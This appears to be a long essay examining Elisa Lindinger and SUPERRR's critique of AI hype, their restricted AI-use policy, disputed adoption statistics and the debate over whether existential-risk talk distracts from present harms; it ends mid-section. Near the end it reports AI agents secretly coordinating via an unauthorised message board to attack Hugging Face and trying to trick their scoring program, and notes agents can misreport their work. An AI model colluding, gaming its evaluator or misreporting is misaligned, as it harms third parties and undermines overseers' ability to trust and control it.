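# Elisa Lindinger's critique of AI hype and industry-led AI policy

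## Elisa Lindinger, SUPERRR and the decision to limit its use of AI

Elisa Lindinger is a co-founder of SUPERRR, a feminist non-profit organisation in Berlin that works on digital policy. She argues that exaggerated promises about artificial intelligence let large technology companies decide what society discusses and what it pays for. She thinks the harm AI already causes, such as discrimination, exploited labour and heavy energy and water use, gets too little attention. In September 2025 she published a post explaining why SUPERRR hardly uses AI in its own work. The post spread much more widely than she had intended and drew her deeper into a debate she had hoped to leave.

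*Generative AI* means systems that produce text, images, sound or code from patterns learned in large amounts of data. Older algorithmic systems mostly sort or analyse information. According to *Hyper-visible?*, an article from the Schirn, an art museum in Frankfurt, a generative system calculates what is statistically probable given existing data, and so produces something that looks new. *AI hype* means exaggerated claims about what AI does or will do, which create pressure to adopt or pay for it. *Existential risk* is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

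Lindinger has expressed her views mostly in interviews and short texts. SUPERRR also publishes a lot under its own name, and colleagues such as her co-founder Julia Kloiber speak for it, so a SUPERRR position is not necessarily a statement by Lindinger.

### From archaeology to "what for?"

Lindinger trained in prehistoric archaeology, a field she called niche and very data-driven in an interview with George Anadiotis for the podcast Orchestrate all the Things (2025); HackerNoon carries the written version. According to her re:publica conference biography, *Elisa Lindinger*, she studied 3D scanning of artefacts and machine learning for archaeological data. She also designed research databases for an archive of graffiti at Musawwarat and for the German Archaeological Institute's work at the pyramids of Meroe, both in Sudan. Later she joined the computing department of HTW Berlin, a university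 of applied sciences, where she worked on setting up a research centre for culture and computer science.

Lindinger has worked on machine learning projects and has kept up with the field out of interest. "I'm not against the mathematics behind it," she told Anadiotis in the HackerNoon interview. She objects to how people use the technology and how companies sell it.

Lindinger left academia for civil society work and joined the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany, a non-profit that promotes open data, open-source software and open government. There she directed the Prototype Fund, which *Elisa Lindinger*, a text published by SUPERRR, describes as Germany's first public funding program for freelance software developers. Individuals and small teams could apply for money to build open-source tools, for instance in data security or civic technology.

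Lindinger's entry in Speakerinnen, a directory of women speakers (*Elisa Lindinger*), describes the fund's focus while she was director as "Artificial Intelligence beyond the hype". That fits the fund's fifth call for applications, which Katharina Meyer (2018) presented for the foundation in *Letting machines learn*. Meyer wrote that AI and machine learning were "on everyone's lips – but mostly not in our hands", and that the fund wanted more people to take part in shaping them. This suspicion of hype predates today's chatbots, but the response to it has changed. The program's approach in 2018 was to pay more people to build AI, whereas seven years later Lindinger decided to limit its use at her own organisation, SUPERRR.

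She told Anadiotis that the open-technology movement bothered her because she could not say what it was for. Open data means publishing data so that anyone can reuse it, and open source does the same for program code. Both are methods that a company or a government can use for good or bad ends. "Openness is not a goal for me. It's a tool," she said in the HackerNoon interview. Her goal was a more just and equitable society, and she and Kloiber found no room in an existing organisation to pursue it.

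So in 2019 Lindinger and Julia Kloiber founded their own organisation, SUPERRR Lab. Kloiber came from the same circles. She had worked with the Mozilla Foundation and the Open Knowledge Foundation and had co-founded the Prototype Fund, according to Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Julia Kloiber*. In its *Tätigkeitsbericht für das Jahr 2025* (activity report for 2025), SUPERRR Lab gives its purpose as researching, testing and spreading the means for a just digital transformation, and it names open infrastructure and free access to knowledge among the foundations. The organisation still values openness but ties it to a stated goal, which Lindinger had felt was missing before.

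Lindinger came to ask "What for?" of any technology. The question rests on a view she explained in *5 Questions for…Elisa Lindinger, Co-Founder SUPERRR Lab*, an interview with BMZ Digital.Global, a platform of the German development ministry. She said that people use technology for a purpose and that it "does not act on its own, nor is it a force of nature". If that is right, nobody has to accept a new system simply because it has arrived, since the people who chose to build it and those choosing to buy it can give their reasons.

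### What SUPERRR means by a feminist approach

For SUPERRR, feminism covers more than equality between women and men. A feminist approach "means reducing injustices and redistributing power", Lindinger told BMZ Digital.Global. SUPERRR's feminism is intersectional, according to HSLU's *New Purple Code Episode with Elisa Lindinger*, the notes to a podcast in which she appeared. Intersectional feminists look at how disadvantages by gender, race, disability or income overlap in one person's life. SUPERRR, which sums up its outlook as "Digital policy is social policy", does research, develops policy proposals, brings groups together and helps them work out their own visions of the future.

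The fullest statement of these values is SUPERRR Lab's *The Feminist Tech Principles, Iteration 1*, a set of twelve guidelines for people who make technology or write policy about it. Lindinger, Kloiber and two colleagues developed them with 21 outside activists, researchers, designers and others. The group sorted the principles into four levels, from the planet down to the individual self. The text is deliberately unfinished, and SUPERRR also turned it into a deck of workshop cards. The deck includes blank cards so that participants can add their own principles, according to HOLO's *AI Anarchies*.

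Several of the principles apply directly to AI. In one, the drafters demand that companies make visible the mined resources and the labour, unseen by most users, that digital technology depends on, end exploitative working conditions and share profits fairly along the supply chain. In another, they argue that some technologies "are simply too harmful to be deployed in the first place", so societies need red lines and procedures for a veto. A third gives people a say over how, for what purposes and for how long others use their data.

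The second of these is unusual for a set of design guidelines because it allows for deciding that a system should not be built or used. Most advice on responsible technology is about how to build or use a system well, and assumes that the system will exist. SUPERRR Lab's principles were in circulation well before the 2025 post. Nicole Winchell discussed how to adopt them in her interview with SUPERRR in *Rebooting* (Winchell, 2023). When Lindinger wrote about generative AI, she could apply a standard that SUPERRR had already published for technology in general.

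### "AI and Unlikelihood"

Lindinger told Anadiotis for HackerNoon that the post began with the new invitations she was receiving every day to discuss AI or run workshops on feminist AI, along with offers of coaching in how to write prompts. SUPERRR was politely declining most of them, she said. She felt that other equally important subjects, such as social cohesion and the protection of children online, were dropping out of the conversation, so she decided to explain the refusals once and then be done with the topic.

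In its review of the year, SUPERRR (2025) also recalled hearing from many organisations that were struggling to decide on their own rules for AI. It would normally have kept such a rule internal, but it published this one to show that there was an alternative to following the hype. It also thought that a group whose work is to criticise large technology companies ought to act accordingly.

Lindinger objects partly to the label "AI", which lumps together techniques that have little in common, some of them useful and well researched, others risky and hard to assess. Anadiotis illustrates the point with a thought experiment from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor: if people called bicycles, trains and aeroplanes just "vehicles", they could hardly describe a traffic problem, let alone solve one. Lindinger told him that once "AI" becomes a placeholder, people begin to imagine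 an omnipotent machine and the talk turns into "Terminator all the way down". With this joke she criticises loose language, but it does not by itself answer the researchers who argue for existential risk in specific terms.

Her objections to generative AI start with how companies make it. In Anadiotis's summary of her position for HackerNoon, the industry seriously damages the environment and relies on invisible labour. It also treats some languages and kinds of knowledge as more valuable than others, which affects who appears in the results and how. Anadiotis also mentions large-scale copyright breaches and "model collapse", the decline in quality that can follow when developers train models on the output of other models. She thinks hype lets people make grand promises without facing these problems.

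The art and technology magazine HOLO quoted a different kind of argument from Lindinger on 5 September, in *Feminism Will Not Be Automated* (2025). She wrote that SUPERRR sees feminism as a mandate to work on the world and on oneself, and that to hand that work to AI "is to shirk responsibility". Borrowing from Gil Scott-Heron's "The Revolution Will Not Be Televised", she added that SUPERRR's feminism would not be automated. She also wrote, "We want to be good ancestors," and called opting out "the first step of resistance".

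Much of the reasoning rests on the phrase about ancestors, which HOLO connects to systems that extract resources and perpetuate historical injustices. Lindinger had told BMZ Digital.Global that training data are archives of past decisions, so a system that learns from them reproduces the sexism and racism in those decisions. Anyone who relies on such a system today helps pass that sexism and racism on to people who had no say in the decisions. Lindinger is an archaeologist, and Bits & Bäume's *Elisa Lindinger* (2022), her profile for the 2022 conference on technology and sustainability, explicitly connects her long view to that background. According to SUPERRR, data workers, who label data and moderate content for AI companies, expressed a similar thought when they told its staff that they were working for those who come after them.

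These two kinds of argument need different support. Whether AI production harms workers or the climate, and how badly, is a question of evidence, and the answer is the same for everyone. The claim about shirking responsibility follows from SUPERRR's understanding of feminism, so an organisation with a different purpose could reject it without making a factual error. The claim also needs narrowing, because SUPERRR regularly gives work to outside translators and artists, so the objection cannot be to delegation itself. It has to be that a model, unlike a person, cannot share SUPERRR's values or answer for the result.

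The post went viral on LinkedIn. It was meant to turn attention away from AI, but it led to more discussion of AI and more requests to its author, including the interview with Anadiotis. He thinks SUPERRR's refusal to blindly adopt generative AI resonated with many people. SUPERRR also reports a large response, which it says encouraged it to publish more about how it works internally. Neither gives figures, and a popular LinkedIn post is weak evidence that other organisations changed what they do.

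### Where SUPERRR draws the line

Lindinger considers AI acceptable only in secondary functions. For example, someone at SUPERRR can use machine translation to get a quick idea of what a foreign-language text is about, but the organisation hires a professional to present its own results in another language. It does the same for original research, art and other content. She considers AI unacceptable when SUPERRR is, as she told Anadiotis for HackerNoon, "translating our values into the products that we publish".

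Her practical reason comes from SUPERRR's experience of using language models for translation. The models put terms that SUPERRR avoids back into the text, and somebody then had to remove them. Lindinger found that this took more work than hiring a skilled translator. Anadiotis links her complaint to "workslop", a recent name for AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to correct or redo it.

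The problem is plausible because models tend to produce probable wording, and a term that SUPERRR avoids may well be the most common one in the training data. Still, this is one organisation's account, without a count of errors or hours. This reason for limiting AI use would also mostly disappear if a model reliably kept to a list of banned terms.

Her other reason is confidentiality. SUPERRR holds data from partner organisations, and she called the idea of feeding it into applications whose handling of data is unknown "sheer horror". This objection applies more broadly, because it holds however good the translation is. But it concerns services run by others, and would weaken if SUPERRR ran a model on its own computers.

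SUPERRR allows narrow uses of AI but firmly bans it from core work, although some of the language about the policy suggests total abstention. HOLO announced that SUPERRR "Opts Out of Generative AI", and Lindinger herself wrote of opting out. SUPERRR refers to a "no AI use" policy, in quotation marks, but says in the same passage that it uses AI "only in very limited ways" and rejects the technology "in its current form".

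The rule is in some tension with SUPERRR's reasons for it. If the objection to generative AI is that it exploits labour and wastes energy, it applies as much to a rough translation that nobody else will read as to a published one. The rule reflects SUPERRR's concern for its own voice and its partners' data more than its concern about how companies build the systems. Using AI less reduces SUPERRR's part in the harm only slightly, but SUPERRR says it hopes to inspire others by example. It adds that it never meant to blame people who choose differently.

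AlgorithmWatch, which also campaigns against irresponsible uses of digital technology, has chosen differently from SUPERRR. It shares many of SUPERRR's criticisms and calls the energy and water consumption of generative AI enormous, but it has written guidelines for using these systems because it thinks they can help its mission if staff use them responsibly. AlgorithmWatch asks its staff to weigh benefits against risks, while SUPERRR has made one decision in advance for everything it publishes.

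## How hype lets technology companies set the agenda

AlgorithmWatch's approach works only if staff can judge what an AI system is good for and what it costs. Lindinger thinks the companies that sell these systems make this hard. In her account, people first use one name, "AI", for methods that have little in common, so nobody can judge a particular use. Sellers present adoption as inevitable, and people adopt AI out of fear of missing out instead of for good reasons. When critics point to present harms, AI's supporters reply by promising future benefits. Money and political attention then go to what the companies want to build instead of to other subjects.

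She made these points separately, most of them in the interview on HackerNoon, where Anadiotis often paraphrases her. SUPERRR has added detail and figures in posts on its website, but two of its most striking figures are unreliable.

### One name for different methods

The comparison with vehicles, from Narayanan and Kapoor's book on AI "snake oil", also shows how a broad term can confuse a policy debate. If a town council had to vote on whether vehicles are good for the town, opponents would cite deaths in lorry accidents and supporters would cite the health benefits of cycling. Both would be right, but neither fact would help the council decide on a bus lane. A similar problem arises with "AI" when people apply a fact about one system to another.

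SUPERRR's post *AI Myths* lists this as the first of three myths. The post came out of an event series at a public library in Berlin's Pankow district in January 2026, where Lindinger and Kloiber took part in the opening session. SUPERRR lists large language models and programs that recognise printed characters, divide an image into its parts, or sort people by interest for advertisers. These methods differ in their data, uses, risks and carbon footprint, so SUPERRR asks people to name the one they mean.

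*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast cancer screening with or without AI support. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, while pairs of radiologists without it detected 73.8%, and there were no more false alarms with AI. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though the difference was not statistically significant.

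The system in this trial analyses X-ray images and does not generate text. It is a good example of what Lindinger calls useful and well-researched approaches. The trial justifies saying that AI helps cancer patients, but that is no reason for a ministry to buy a chatbot. Rejecting all AI because chatbots make things up would also mean rejecting a screening method backed by a large randomised trial.

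SUPERRR's remedy of naming the method works less well for large language models, because the same model can translate, write software and work on mathematics. SUPERRR's own rule on machine translation depends on how the technology is used. Lindinger's wording in the HackerNoon interview is better on this point, because she asks people to talk about specific applications.

SUPERRR makes the single-label mistake itself later in the same post. It argues that AI models reproduce the past and that newer data will not fix this, because so much new content is AI-made junk. It cites a 2024 analysis as evidence, saying that large language models had already translated 57% of the content on the internet, often incorrectly. The figure matches one in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024), but that figure measures something else.

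Thompson and colleagues started with a large collection of web sentences that software had already matched with translations. They joined the matches into groups, so an English sentence and its Spanish and Portuguese versions counted as one group of three. This produced 6.38 billion sentences in 90 languages, with 57.1% in groups of three or more languages. That percentage includes the original sentences but excludes sentences without a translation. The share across the whole web is much lower, since only 9.4% of the English sentences and 17.5% of the French sentences in the underlying data had any translation.

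SUPERRR also wrongly presented the study as a finding about large language models. The study is about machine translation in general, and its web pages date from December 2017 to February 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT came out.

SUPERRR's concern about models for languages other than English has better support than the figure itself. Thompson and colleagues found that translations got worse as the number of languages rose. Sentences that appeared in eight or more languages scored 6.2 points lower on an automatic quality measure than sentences that appeared in two. They took this as a sign of machine translation, and concluded that machines had produced a large part of all web text in languages with little text online. Much of it seemed to start as poor English articles that somebody had translated in bulk to earn advertising money. The study also suggests a partial remedy, since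 developers could use the number of languages a sentence appears in to find bad text and leave it out of training.

### Pressure instead of reasons

Lindinger compares the enthusiasm for AI in boardrooms to the craze for Labubu dolls, where the point is to be part of it. She said in the HackerNoon interview that her "alarm bells go off" when a seller tries to pressure her, and she suspects that such a seller does not want her to look closely. She would like organisations to ask what they want instead of what they have to do. SUPERRR's *Bye Bye 2025* (2025) says more generally that most people assume by default that existing conditions cannot be changed.

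If a technology is inevitable, the only decision left is when to buy it, and nobody needs to explain what it is for. Fear of missing out can still be reasonable, because a company whose competitors gain from AI loses something by waiting. So it matters whether the organisations that adopted AI have benefited.

Critics of hype often cite the figure that 95% of organisations see no measurable return on generative AI. Anadiotis mentions it in his article about Lindinger but adds that critics of the figure consider its method flawed. SUPERRR's *AI*, a post by one of Lindinger's colleagues written after the last library event, repeats the figure without that warning. Lindinger doesn't rely on it in either of her interviews.

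The number comes from Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Divide*, a report from Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. They found that 60% of organisations had looked into an AI tool built for a specific task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into successful use. They counted a tool as successful if users or executives had noticed a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit.

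Fortune (2025) made the report famous that August, presenting it as a finding about pilot programs. It reported that about 5% of them rapidly increased revenue and that the vast majority stalled. It also described a larger sample than the report does, with 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees.

In a 2026 video for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin pointed out that four in five organisations never piloted such a tool, so they cannot have failed at it. Of the 20% that did, a quarter succeeded. If the 5% comes from the 52 interviews, as Wiblin thinks, it represents two or three organisations, and one or two different answers would have changed the headline. According to LeadDev's *If 95% of generative AI pilots fail, what’s going wrong?* (2025), Kevin Werbach of the Wharton business school complained that the report does not explain how the 95% was calculated.

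The number also leaves out general chatbots, the most common way of using generative AI. About 40% of organisations had successfully introduced them, and Challapally and colleagues found staff using personal AI tools for work at more than 90% of the companies they surveyed. They acknowledged some weaknesses, calling their figures "directionally accurate" and conceding that six months may be too short to judge a complex system.

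Lindinger's colleague at SUPERRR attributes the 95% to "AI slop", content that looks plausible but helps nobody. Challapally and colleagues instead blame tools that do not learn from feedback or fit into daily work, and write that model quality does not seem to determine success or failure. Slop may still be part of the explanation, since worries about output quality ranked second among the obstacles people rated.

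They propose AI agents that remember and adapt as the solution, and they name NANDA's own work as part of the infrastructure for them. Wiblin points out that all four authors were developing or selling such systems. The four also tell companies that the window for getting this right is "rapidly narrowing". Critics quote the document against AI hype, but it ends by putting the kind of pressure on companies that alarms Lindinger.

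*Firm Data on AI*, by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, has since provided better evidence from a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The executives responded between November 2025 and January 2026, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*. About 69% of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% on average and cut employment by 0.7%.

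A second survey had somewhat more positive results. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives and found large differences between firms. According to the Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix*, executives credited AI with an average labour productivity gain of 1.8% in 2025 and expected a gain of 3.0% in 2026. The median firm planned to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026, while the mean was $8.3 million, so a few very large spenders account for most of the planned spending.

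Lindinger told BMZ Digital.Global, partly in jest, that the promised efficiency gains were not being realised, "in fact, quite the opposite". The lack of gains was a fair description of most firms up to the beginning of 2026. But "quite the opposite" goes too far, because firms that saw no effect had not become less efficient, and the smaller survey found a modest gain on average. Both surveys rely on executives' beliefs about their own firms, and the larger one ended before the much stronger models of 2026 came out.

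### Future benefits and present costs

Anadiotis sums up Lindinger's third step as a slogan: AI can help cure cancer or offer free education to the whole world, so we need data centres. This leaves open which kind of AI would cure cancer, whether that kind needs those data centres, and who would get the treatment. The mammography trial, for instance, does little to justify building data centres for chatbots. A data centre also burdens particular people now, and they may not be the ones who benefit later.

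That is an objection to a bad inference, and it holds even if the promises come true. Lindinger also told BMZ Digital.Global that many promises of the AI boom are "completely exaggerated". Since then, some promises that many people would have called completely exaggerated have come true.

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. A mathematician disputes the credit for the method, but a computer has checked the proof. In May, an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about distances between points in a plane, and nine outside mathematicians verified the result (*OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated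 reasoning…*, The Decoder, May 2026).

These results also count against SUPERRR's statement that a model trained on historical data "by definition" reproduces the past, because a proof that nobody had found before is new whatever the model was trained on. The statement is more plausible for social norms, where no proof checker corrects what a model learned from old books and official decisions.

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal accepted that AI can now solve major mathematical problems. They objected that companies treat famous problems as a benchmark, while mathematicians solve them to understand something. Their objection is very close to Lindinger's question, "What for?"

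In ordinary research, the gains are real but uneven. In *AI in Science* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who estimated that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% that it had shrunk. The researchers, from Google, Google DeepMind and a research group at MIT, conclude that the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking. Lindinger similarly complained that in translation, the time a model saved in writing went into correcting the result. The two cases are only partly alike, because a scientist with more good ideas than time to test them is better off than a translator repairing a bad text.

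Resource use is the harm SUPERRR most often sets against such benefits. The second myth it disputes is that AI's high resource consumption will soon stop being a problem. SUPERRR replies that large models will stay resource-intensive and that efficiency gains will be limited. It points out that technology companies are considering nuclear power for their data centres. It also expects "agentic" AI, meaning assistants that carry out tasks on their own, to send large amounts of data to data centres constantly.

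This confuses the energy used per task with total consumption, which is the energy per task multiplied by the number of tasks. If the energy per task fell to a tenth and people ran twenty times as many tasks, the total would still double. The companies' interest in nuclear power suggests that they expect the total to grow, but it isn't evidence that efficiency per task will improve slowly. SUPERRR doesn't need to claim that it will, because total consumption is what affects the climate. Its point about agents is stronger. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, that was 880,000 hours of agent work on a single question.

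SUPERRR also writes that the models agents need are far too large to run on smartphones in the foreseeable future. That is true of the biggest models, but smaller language models already run on phones, and Apple and Google build them into theirs. A phone can summarise a message without a data centre, although a long, multi-step task usually still needs one. SUPERRR asks whether anyone needs a chain of smartphones, data centres and nuclear power plants to book a restaurant table. The answer depends on which model the agent uses, so SUPERRR should have applied its own first rule here.

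### What drops out of the discussion

Lindinger's concern about power extends beyond AI. She told BMZ Digital.Global that digitalisation is concentrating power and that large technology companies and some political parties are moving closer together. In her view, an industry is enriching itself with the data of entire societies "under the buzzword 'innovation'". Her colleague goes further in SUPERRR's post on the library events, writing that the people who profit from AI spending spread grand myths because they realise they have no viable business model. The post offers no evidence for this claim about their motives.

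One could measure whether AI displaces other subjects, for example by counting research grants or hours of parliamentary debate before and after 2022. Neither Lindinger nor SUPERRR has offered such a count. Her evidence is her own inbox and the requests that reach SUPERRR, a single organisation that would get more invitations about AI than most because it works on digital policy.

There is some evidence that companies direct money to departments where results are easy to see. Challapally and colleagues asked executives to divide an imaginary $100 of AI spending between departments. Sales and marketing got the largest share, although some of the most dramatic savings came from administrative work. The researchers attribute this to how easily sales departments can show results. But their report gives the share as about 50% in one place and about 70% in another, so the exact size of the effect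 is unclear.

Lindinger's colleague found the visitors to the library events surprisingly critical of AI. One older man asked whether the problems under discussion were really social problems that technology could not solve. The colleague admits that people who go out on a freezing January evening to hear about AI myths are not typical. But although these visitors had not fallen for the hype, they still spent the evening talking about AI. Companies can set the agenda without convincing people, as long as people feel the need to respond. SUPERRR feels that need too, and held three public sessions on AI even though it thinks the subject gets too much attention.

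According to Anadiotis, Lindinger believes that her two examples of neglected subjects, social cohesion and the protection of children online, have nothing to do with AI. That is hard to maintain for child protection, because people can use generative AI to make abusive images of children or to impersonate someone a child trusts. A more modest version of her point still holds, because many of the safeguards she has in mind concern platform design and how people treat each other, and a debate that begins with AI may never cover them.

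### Would the problems remain without the hype?

Some critics of the AI industry think hype is the wrong target. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer write, "Hype is not the real problem – the projects are." They define hype as a promise that a tool can do something it cannot, which makes calling something hype a technical claim. They do not deny that there is plenty of hype, but they think hardly any problem would go away if it vanished.

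Blix and Glimmer give the example of the US State Department, which uses AI to search social media and cancel the visas of foreigners whose views conflict with its policy. The system will pick out some people by mistake, but a more accurate one would not solve the problem. They argue that if the aim is to deport many people and frighten the rest into silence, the mistakes don't harm the project and may even help it, because nobody can be sure of being safe.

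They make a similar argument about wages. An employer who tells staff that AI could replace them gains bargaining power, even if AI does the work less well. Critics do not protect workers by proving that a chatbot does worse work, because companies often accept lower quality at a much lower price, as the spread of cheap furniture and fast fashion shows.

Much of Lindinger's argument already answers Blix and Glimmer's objection, which was not directed at her. She wants to identify who benefits from a system and hold them to account, and she asked BMZ Digital.Global what an innovation is worth if it does not serve society. For her, hype matters because of what it lets companies do. Her first, third and fourth steps would still apply if every promise about AI came true, because someone would still have to ask which system, at whose expense and instead of what.

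The objection does apply to her remarks about exaggerated promises and missing efficiency gains, and even more to SUPERRR's use of the 95% figure. These are claims about performance, so they weaken as models improve. The same is true of Blix and Glimmer's claim that AI models are inherently unsuited to telling truth from nonsense, which is hard to reconcile with agents that produce correct proofs of hard theorems, even if a separate program checks them.

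They also underrate how criticising hype can help buyers. If a small charity or a public authority with a limited budget finds out that a product does not do what the seller promised, it has a good reason not to buy it. They see the advertising as aimed at investors and corporate customers, and as a threat to anyone who is not a venture capitalist. But Lindinger gets offers of coaching in how to write prompts, and the organisations around SUPERRR have to decide whether to pay for AI.

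## Does talk of existential risk distract from present harms?

The *distraction argument* is the claim that talk of existential risk or future benefits draws attention away from present harms and from who holds power. Lindinger clearly makes the argument about future benefits, for instance when she objects to justifying data centres with the promise of a cancer cure. She has said much less about existential risk and seems never to have written about it at length. Readers have to infer her view from a joke, a few remarks about humanising technology and some short texts by SUPERRR.

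### What Lindinger and SUPERRR have said

In the HackerNoon interview, Lindinger mocked loose talk about "AI" with a joke about "Terminator all the way down". She did not say that researchers who warn of extinction are wrong, or that companies plant the idea.

The bad future she did describe in that interview is ruled by people. In Anadiotis's paraphrase, she warned that people who follow the hype will picture the future as a warped copy of the past, with "tech bros" building an "AI Empire".

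She was more direct with BMZ Digital.Global. Asked how to keep AI systems free of bias, she said that "we should not humanize AI" but find the people who benefit from it and make them aware of the problem or hold them accountable. She similarly doubted that it helps to give technology such a special role in disinformation, saying that technology "does not act on its own". She pointed out that propaganda was central to the Third Reich long before the internet, and that technical measures against it treat the symptoms, not the causes.

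SUPERRR takes the same position in its post on AI myths. It wants people to stop humanising technology, arguing that AI "dreams, makes mistakes, deceives, and understands" about as much as a vacuum cleaner does. In *KI*, an event announcement on the listings site Rausgegangen, SUPERRR listed "Soon AI will be more intelligent than humans" as a common narrative about AI and said it wanted to move past both hype and fear.

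*Taking a Look at the most common AI myths* (2026), a zine that grew out of SUPERRR's library events, lists eight myths, the last of which is "AI will become our overlord". SUPERRR collected the myths from what it heard at the events, so this worry evidently came up there. It is unclear from the heading whether SUPERRR considers the idea impossible, very unlikely or simply useful to somebody. Julia Kloiber wrote about the events in *The AI Hype Is Not A Niche Topic*, an essay for Publix, a centre for journalism in Berlin. She names the narratives that AI will take people's jobs, that it is the future and that nobody can stop it, but she does not mention human extinction.

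The distraction argument about existential risk combines three claims, and only the first is clearly Lindinger's. She says that treating AI as an agent hides the people responsible for it. Second, many critics claim that stories about extinction benefit the companies that build AI. SUPERRR's Zara Rahman comes close to this when she says that people who profit from AI spread grand myths about it, but she does not single out extinction. Third, critics claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Lindinger believes that AI crowds out other subjects and that promised benefits overshadow existing damage. She could easily say the same about fear of extinction, but she has not done so on record.

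Critics other than Lindinger have argued that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that debates about a hypothetical AI that escapes human control systematically push aside questions about data ownership, resource extraction and the concentration of power. It also argues that alarm about AI gives industry insiders more authority at the expense of democratic debate. Lindinger might well agree with these claims, but they are not hers.

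### Machine behaviour and human responsibility

Some research on how people talk about AI supports Lindinger's point about humanising it. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes a proposal by Johnson and Verdicchio to count the people around the software as part of an AI system. They caution that debates about AI risk can confuse the autonomy of machines with the autonomy of the humans who cause the harm. If an employer screens applicants with a biased program, saying "the AI discriminated" leaves out the company that sold the program and the manager who kept using it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of humanising language models, also warns that organisations may obscure human decisions by overstating how independent their systems are.

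However, her statement that technology "does not act on its own" can mean either that people remain responsible for what a system does or that a system does only what people intend. The difference matters because of an incident that happened more than a year after she said it.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research found that the agents had also spent days trying to trick the program that scored their work (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

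OpenAI did not ask its agents to attack Hugging Face, so software can do serious things that nobody intended. But OpenAI built the agents, chose the test and ran it, so it has to answer for the attack, just as an owner has to answer for a dog that bites a postman. California took this view when it sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, November 2026).

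SUPERRR's comparison with a vacuum cleaner has the same problem. Unlike a vacuum cleaner, an AI agent can produce a false account of its own work. A language model may understand nothing and have no wish to deceive anyone, but someone supervising the agent still needs to know whether its reports will mislead them.

Playing down such behaviour could even make it harder to hold companies accountable. A company that causes harm by accident will often say that nobody could have foreseen it. To rebut this, a court or regulator needs evidence that similar systems were known to behave in unintended ways. Much of that evidence comes from researchers who worry about losing control of AI. Lindinger wants to find the people responsible, so this research is useful to her even if she thinks the researchers exaggerate the eventual danger.

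### Who gains from grand stories about AI?

Rahman made her remark about Anthropic at the last of the January library events. The company had just published a "constitution" for its AI model Claude. One visitor had at first taken this as a good sign that the makers were thinking about the model's effects on society, but had begun to wonder. Rahman recalls her answer in *AI myths and AI slop* (2026), an issue of her newsletter distillations/constellations. She called the publication "a fantastic example of myth creation", because it suggests that a product has rights and can have as much influence as a country.

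Anthropic gives a more practical purpose, which is to train Claude. The document describes the values and behaviour the company wants the model to have. Anthropic also concedes that the legal sense of "constitution" can mislead, and says it means something closer to a person's constitution, or basic nature.

That explanation only partly answers Rahman. It deals with the comparison to a country, but talk of a person's nature humanises the product at least as much. On the other hand, the document is more than a story if Anthropic trains Claude on it. It also records what the company has decided its product should do, so outsiders can compare the text with how Claude behaves. Lindinger asks people to look for the humans behind a system, and the people behind this document have put their names to it. But it does not give the public any power to enforce it.

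The claim that stories of extinction serve companies goes further than Rahman's remark about a grand name for a product. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examined this claim in detail in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructing it from press articles that included a 2023 editorial in *Nature*. *Nature*'s editors argued that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race to develop AI, which attracts investment and weakens calls for regulation. They also thought such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

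Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that fear of extinction has these effects. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this better, because it attracted the money and the rapid development that followed made more people worry. Executives signed a well-known 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, but so did many academics and others with no stake in the industry. Companies with dangerous products have usually played down the danger, as tobacco and energy companies did. Frightening politicians would also be a risky way to avoid regulation.

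Risto Uuk, a co-author of the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called for a six-month pause in AI development, so the paper does not come from a neutral party. Its argument about investment is still convincing, but it is less convincing on whether companies benefit. A company that warns its product could end humanity is also telling investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful, and the warning can make it look like the responsible company in the field. An executive can believe the warning and also profit from it, and the profit has no bearing on whether the warning is true.

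### Does one worry crowd out another?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best direct test of whether talk of existential risk crowds out concern about present harms. The two political scientists, from the University of Zurich, ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 3,000 split equally between the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States.

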